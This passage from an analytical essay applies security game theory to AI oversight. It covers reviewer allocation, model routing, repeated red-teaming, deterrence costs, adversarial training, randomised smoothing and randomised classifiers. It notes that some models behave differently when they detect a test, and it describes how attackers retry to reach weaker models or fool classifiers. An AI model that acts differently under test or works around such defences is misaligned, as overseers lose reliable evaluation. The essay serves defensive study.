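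The result is much worse if reviews miss things. Suppose a full review catches only 60 per cent of faults. Even with full coverage, the expected harm in medicine is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. The developer can hold the worst case to that figure by covering medicine fully and law one third of the time, which takes fewer reviewers than it has. Hiring more reviewers can't lower the worst case further if they miss the same faults. If reviews caught 80 per cent of faults, the original team could bring the worst case down to 2.13.

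Kim and colleagues say reviews may miss faults because some models behave differently when they detect a test. More reviewers running the same tests would not solve this problem. The developer would need tests that the model can't distinguish from normal use, or continued checks after release.

Kim and colleagues also concede that researchers have no common way to compare human and AI reviewers, which make different kinds of mistakes. Many tasks also span more than one domain. An AI assistant that reads a patient's file, writes a program to analyse it and emails the result can fail because of how the steps interact, even if each step is safe on its own.

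### Choosing a model for each task

Developers often run several models, and the safest may be too slow or expensive to use for every task. In the third part of the proposal, the defender divides the safest model's capacity among tasks, and the attacker looks for tasks that go to weaker models.

In a simple case the arithmetic is the same as for reviewers. Suppose the safest model never fails, an attacker can always exploit the weaker one, and the safest model can handle one and a half of the three domains. The developer should then send 57 per cent of legal questions to the safest model. But an attacker can ask again, and has a 94 per cent chance of reaching the weaker model within five tries. This raises the expected harm in law from 1.71 to 3.76. Assigning each account to one model would help, unless the attacker can open new accounts.

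Kim and colleagues use the attacker to represent both malicious users and accidental failures. Minimax is harder to justify for accidents, as it is for storms and epidemics. A developer that knows how often each model fails by accident could use those rates to assign the models. Kim and colleagues admit that these rates are often unknown and that the developer would have to learn them while the system runs.

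### Finding and repairing flaws

Developers keep testing their models after release and repair the flaws they find. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, proved that this process will eventually stop every attack on a finite list if three conditions hold:

- In every round of testing, each attack that still works has at least some fixed chance ε of being found.
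- The developer repairs every flaw it finds before the next round.
- Later updates never undo a repair.

The proof is short. An attack survives each round with a probability of at most 1 − ε, so it survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. With N attacks on the list, the chance that any of them still works after t rounds is at most

N(1 − ε)ᵗ.

If there are 1,000 attacks and each round has a 1 per cent chance (ε) of finding any given one, about 990 rounds are enough for 95 per cent confidence that none still works. A million attacks would take only about 1,700 rounds, but keeping a 1 per cent chance of finding each one is much harder when there are so many.

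Testing takes far fewer rounds if each repair fixes the underlying weakness instead of blocking only the prompt that exposed it. Suppose 1,000 harmful prompts exploit ten weaknesses, 100 prompts for each, and testers try one of the 1,000 at random each round. Blocking every prompt individually takes about 7,500 rounds on average, while fixing all ten weaknesses takes about 29.

Testers will eventually find a flaw even if their chance of finding it falls each round, as long as it doesn't fall too fast. A chance of 1/t in round t, starting from the second round, is enough. With 1/t², they have a 50 per cent chance of never finding it.

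The third condition is difficult to meet for AI models because further training can weaken earlier safeguards. Majumdar and Chavan suggest adding each attack to a collection and testing every update against all of it. The collection should also include harmless prompts, so that a filter can't pass by blocking everything. Blocking an attack in one retest is weak evidence if the model's answers vary. An attack that works 10 per cent of the time will fail in a single retest 90 per cent of the time, and developers would need to see it fail in 29 retests out of 29 to rule out a success rate that high with 95 per cent confidence.

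The guarantee weakens if the list of attacks keeps growing, for example because a new version of the model accepts longer conversations or can use more tools. Testers may still find each attack eventually, but there may never be a day when no attack works. Suppose a new attack becomes possible every Monday and the developer blocks it by the next Monday. No attack works for longer than a week, but an attacker who keeps looking can always find one.

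### When testing deters an attacker

The second half of Majumdar and Chavan's paper considers how much a developer should spend. The developer chooses how quickly it finds flaws (at rate m) and how quickly it repairs them after a break-in (at rate μ). The attacker sees these rates and decides how much effort to put into searching for a flaw. If it finds one first, it gains v per unit of time until the repair, which takes 1/μ on average. With search effort a, its expected profit is

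(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca,

where r is the attacker's discovery rate per unit of effort and c is the cost of that effort. The fraction is the chance that the attacker finds the flaw before the developer does. A first small amount of effort brings in vr/(mμ) per unit and costs c, so the attacker stays away if

mμ ≥ vr/c.

The developer can therefore deter attacks by finding flaws faster, repairing them faster, or both. If automated tools let the attacker search with a tenth of the effort, the product of the developer's finding and repair rates has to be ten times as high to deter attacks.

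Deterrence may cost the developer more than it saves. In one of the paper's numerical examples, vr/c is 4, the discovery and repair rates both start at 1, and a break-in costs the developer 8 per unit of time. Raising the discovery rate by 1 costs 1.5, and raising the repair rate by 1 costs 2.

| | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Chance of a break-in | Spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
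| No extra spending | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Lowest total cost | 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 |
| Cheapest deterrence | 2.31 | 1.73 | 0 | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 |

The developer's cheapest plan leaves a one in three chance of a break-in. If repairs became slightly cheaper, the developer would buy faster repairs and less testing. Break-ins would then be shorter but just as frequent. These numbers are illustrative, since Majumdar and Chavan did not calibrate them to real attacks.

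The model fits attackers who profit for as long as they have access, such as someone secretly reading a company's documents through its AI assistant, but it doesn't fit an attacker who needs only one dangerous answer. If one success is worth V no matter how quickly the developer repairs the flaw, the condition becomes m ≥ Vr/c, and only faster discovery can deter the attacker. The developer's loss may also fall on people who have no say in its budget, and the developer will then spend less on deterrence than they would want.

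### Training against the worst case

Many safeguards rely on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as harmful and harmless. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers demonstrated attacks on one type of classifier, the spam filter, in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks with small changes to the input.

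Adversarial training, a response to these attacks, turns the contest into a min-max problem. Let w be the classifier's weights, x an input, y its correct label and δ a change to the input that is no larger than some limit. The developer looks for the weights that solve

min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ loss(w; x + δ, y) ].

In practice, a program searches for a change to an input that fools the current classifier, the developer trains the classifier on the altered input with the correct label, and the process repeats. This resembles the defender's problem in the two-site game, where the attacker picks the most damaging attack against each choice of odds. But the program can't check every possible change, so a better search may still find one that works. Training also produces a single fixed classifier, with no randomisation.

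Randomised smoothing does come with a proof. The classifier looks at many copies of the input with different random noise and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the leading answer has probability p > ½ under normally distributed noise of size σ, no change smaller than

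σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the classifier is safe against changes up to 0.64. In practice, it has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

NIST still lists adversarial training and smoothing among the few defences that have proved resilient. Both lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, and adversarial training takes much more computing. Smoothing's guarantee covers only small changes to an input. NIST describes attackers who used ordinary image editing, rather than carefully calculated changes, against a commercial detector of phishing pages. Such a guarantee is even harder to apply to text, because a user can reword a request completely without changing its meaning.

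Game theorists have tried to find out whether smoothing is the best possible defence. Pal and Vidal, in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, study a zero-sum game in which the attacker and the defender each make a small change to the same input. They show that a standard attack and a form of smoothing are best responses to each other under simplifying assumptions, including that the boundary between the classifier's two answers is straight near every input. But the defender could do equally well by always making one well-chosen change, so the result doesn't show that the defender needs to randomise.

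### Choosing between classifiers at random

A defender can also keep two classifiers and pick one at random for each input. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) found that this helps against targeted attacks but rarely against indiscriminate ones.

Suppose two spam filters disagree on a share Δ of messages, and the defender uses the first with probability p. A targeted attacker writes a message that gets past one filter and may also get past the other. An attacker who targets the first filter succeeds with probability 1 − Δ(1 − p), and one who targets the second succeeds with probability 1 − Δp. The defender does best by using each filter half the time, which limits the attacker's chance of success to 1 − Δ/2.

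The gain is small if both filters are good. If each misclassifies 5 per cent of messages, they can disagree on at most 10 per cent, so the attacker still succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time. An attacker who can write a message that gets past both filters always succeeds.

An indiscriminate attacker sends the same kinds of messages whichever filter is in use. Suppose it can slip 10 per cent of messages past either filter, and the two filters misclassify 2 and 6 per cent of the rest. Using only the better filter gives a total error rate of 11.8 per cent, while using each equally often raises it to 13.6 per cent. Vorobeychik and Li acknowledge that real attacks rarely fall neatly into one of the two classes.

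Randomising works better if the classifiers have very different weaknesses. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) tested image classifiers with several kinds of defence and found that attacks designed for one seldom fooled the others. They listed the defences and attacks in a payoff table and solved the zero-sum game by linear programming. The mixed strategy did better than any of the defences they tested did alone. As in any such game, the result covers only the attacks in the table.

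### Randomness and persistent attackers

Randomness can also make a classifier easier to fool. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer. A classifier that draws new noise for each query may eventually give that wrong answer, whereas one with fixed noise gives the same answer every time.

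They then fixed the noise in three published defences to see how much protection the randomness had provided. Smoothing was about as robust with fixed noise as with random noise once it used at least five noisy copies, and a second defence hardly changed. The third, which uses an image generator to clean up inputs, correctly classified 88 per cent of attacked images with random noise but only 67 per cent with fixed noise. Cycling through three fixed noise patterns brought this back to 88 per cent.

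Lucas and colleagues concluded that developers should avoid randomness whenever possible, partly because it makes a defence harder to test. But fixing the noise in a smoothed classifier invalidates its certificate, because an attacker who knows the noise can design an input around it. Lucas and colleagues also cite evidence that randomness helps against attackers who can only send queries and read the answers. Most people who attack a commercial AI model have only this kind of access.

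A developer can avoid part of this conflict by calculating the noise from the input and a secret key. The attacker can't predict the noise, and submitting the same input again produces the same answer. The attacker can still get new noise by changing the input slightly, so the developer also has to limit or punish repeated attempts.

Testing against a fixed set of attacks is a poor way to predict how well any of these defences will work in use. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports that language-model defences that did well on fixed tests have failed once attackers could adapt to them.

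### Where AI fits the theory

Security games suit AI oversight best when people have to do the checking and the things to check can be listed. A developer can list its annotators, data suppliers and areas of use, but it never has enough experts to examine them all. It can also make its random draws on a secure computer and reveal them only to the reviewers. For these tasks, minimax coverage improves on dividing the work evenly and takes only seconds to calculate.

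Automatic filters can check every message. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, point out that the defender is then constrained by false alarms instead of a shortage of guards. Suppose a blatant scam is worth 10 to an attacker, a subtle one 4, and a blocked one nothing. If a filter blocks 60 per cent of messages resembling the blatant scam and none resembling the subtle one, the attacker gains an average of 4 from either. Whether the filter should block more depends on how many legitimate messages it would also stop.

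The harm figures for AI models are much less certain than those for an airport or a harbour. If the true harm from a fault in law in the reviewer example were 12 instead of the assumed 4, the minimax coverage calculated from the assumed figure would leave an expected harm of 5.14 instead of 1.71. A developer that can put an upper limit on each harm can calculate coverage from those limits, as with the payoff ranges discussed earlier, but an upper limit may be hard to justify for the worst misuse of a powerful model.

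A more serious obstacle is that the list of possible attacks is open-ended. Reviewers in the example covered 79 per cent of medicine, but nobody can say what share of all possible medical faults a real team has tested for. Users can combine any wording, document and tool, so the attack that matters may be one that no reviewer thought of. The developer can calculate how to divide its testing, but it can't derive an upper limit on expected harm from the result.

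Even defences that work on average are weaker when attackers can easily try again. An intruder who meets a guard at an airport may go to prison, but a user whose request a chatbot refuses can try again within seconds. Developers can make failed attempts riskier for attackers by closing accounts after repeated attempts or requiring proof of identity for sensitive uses. Neither measure works on an open-weight model, which attackers can run privately and test as often as they like.
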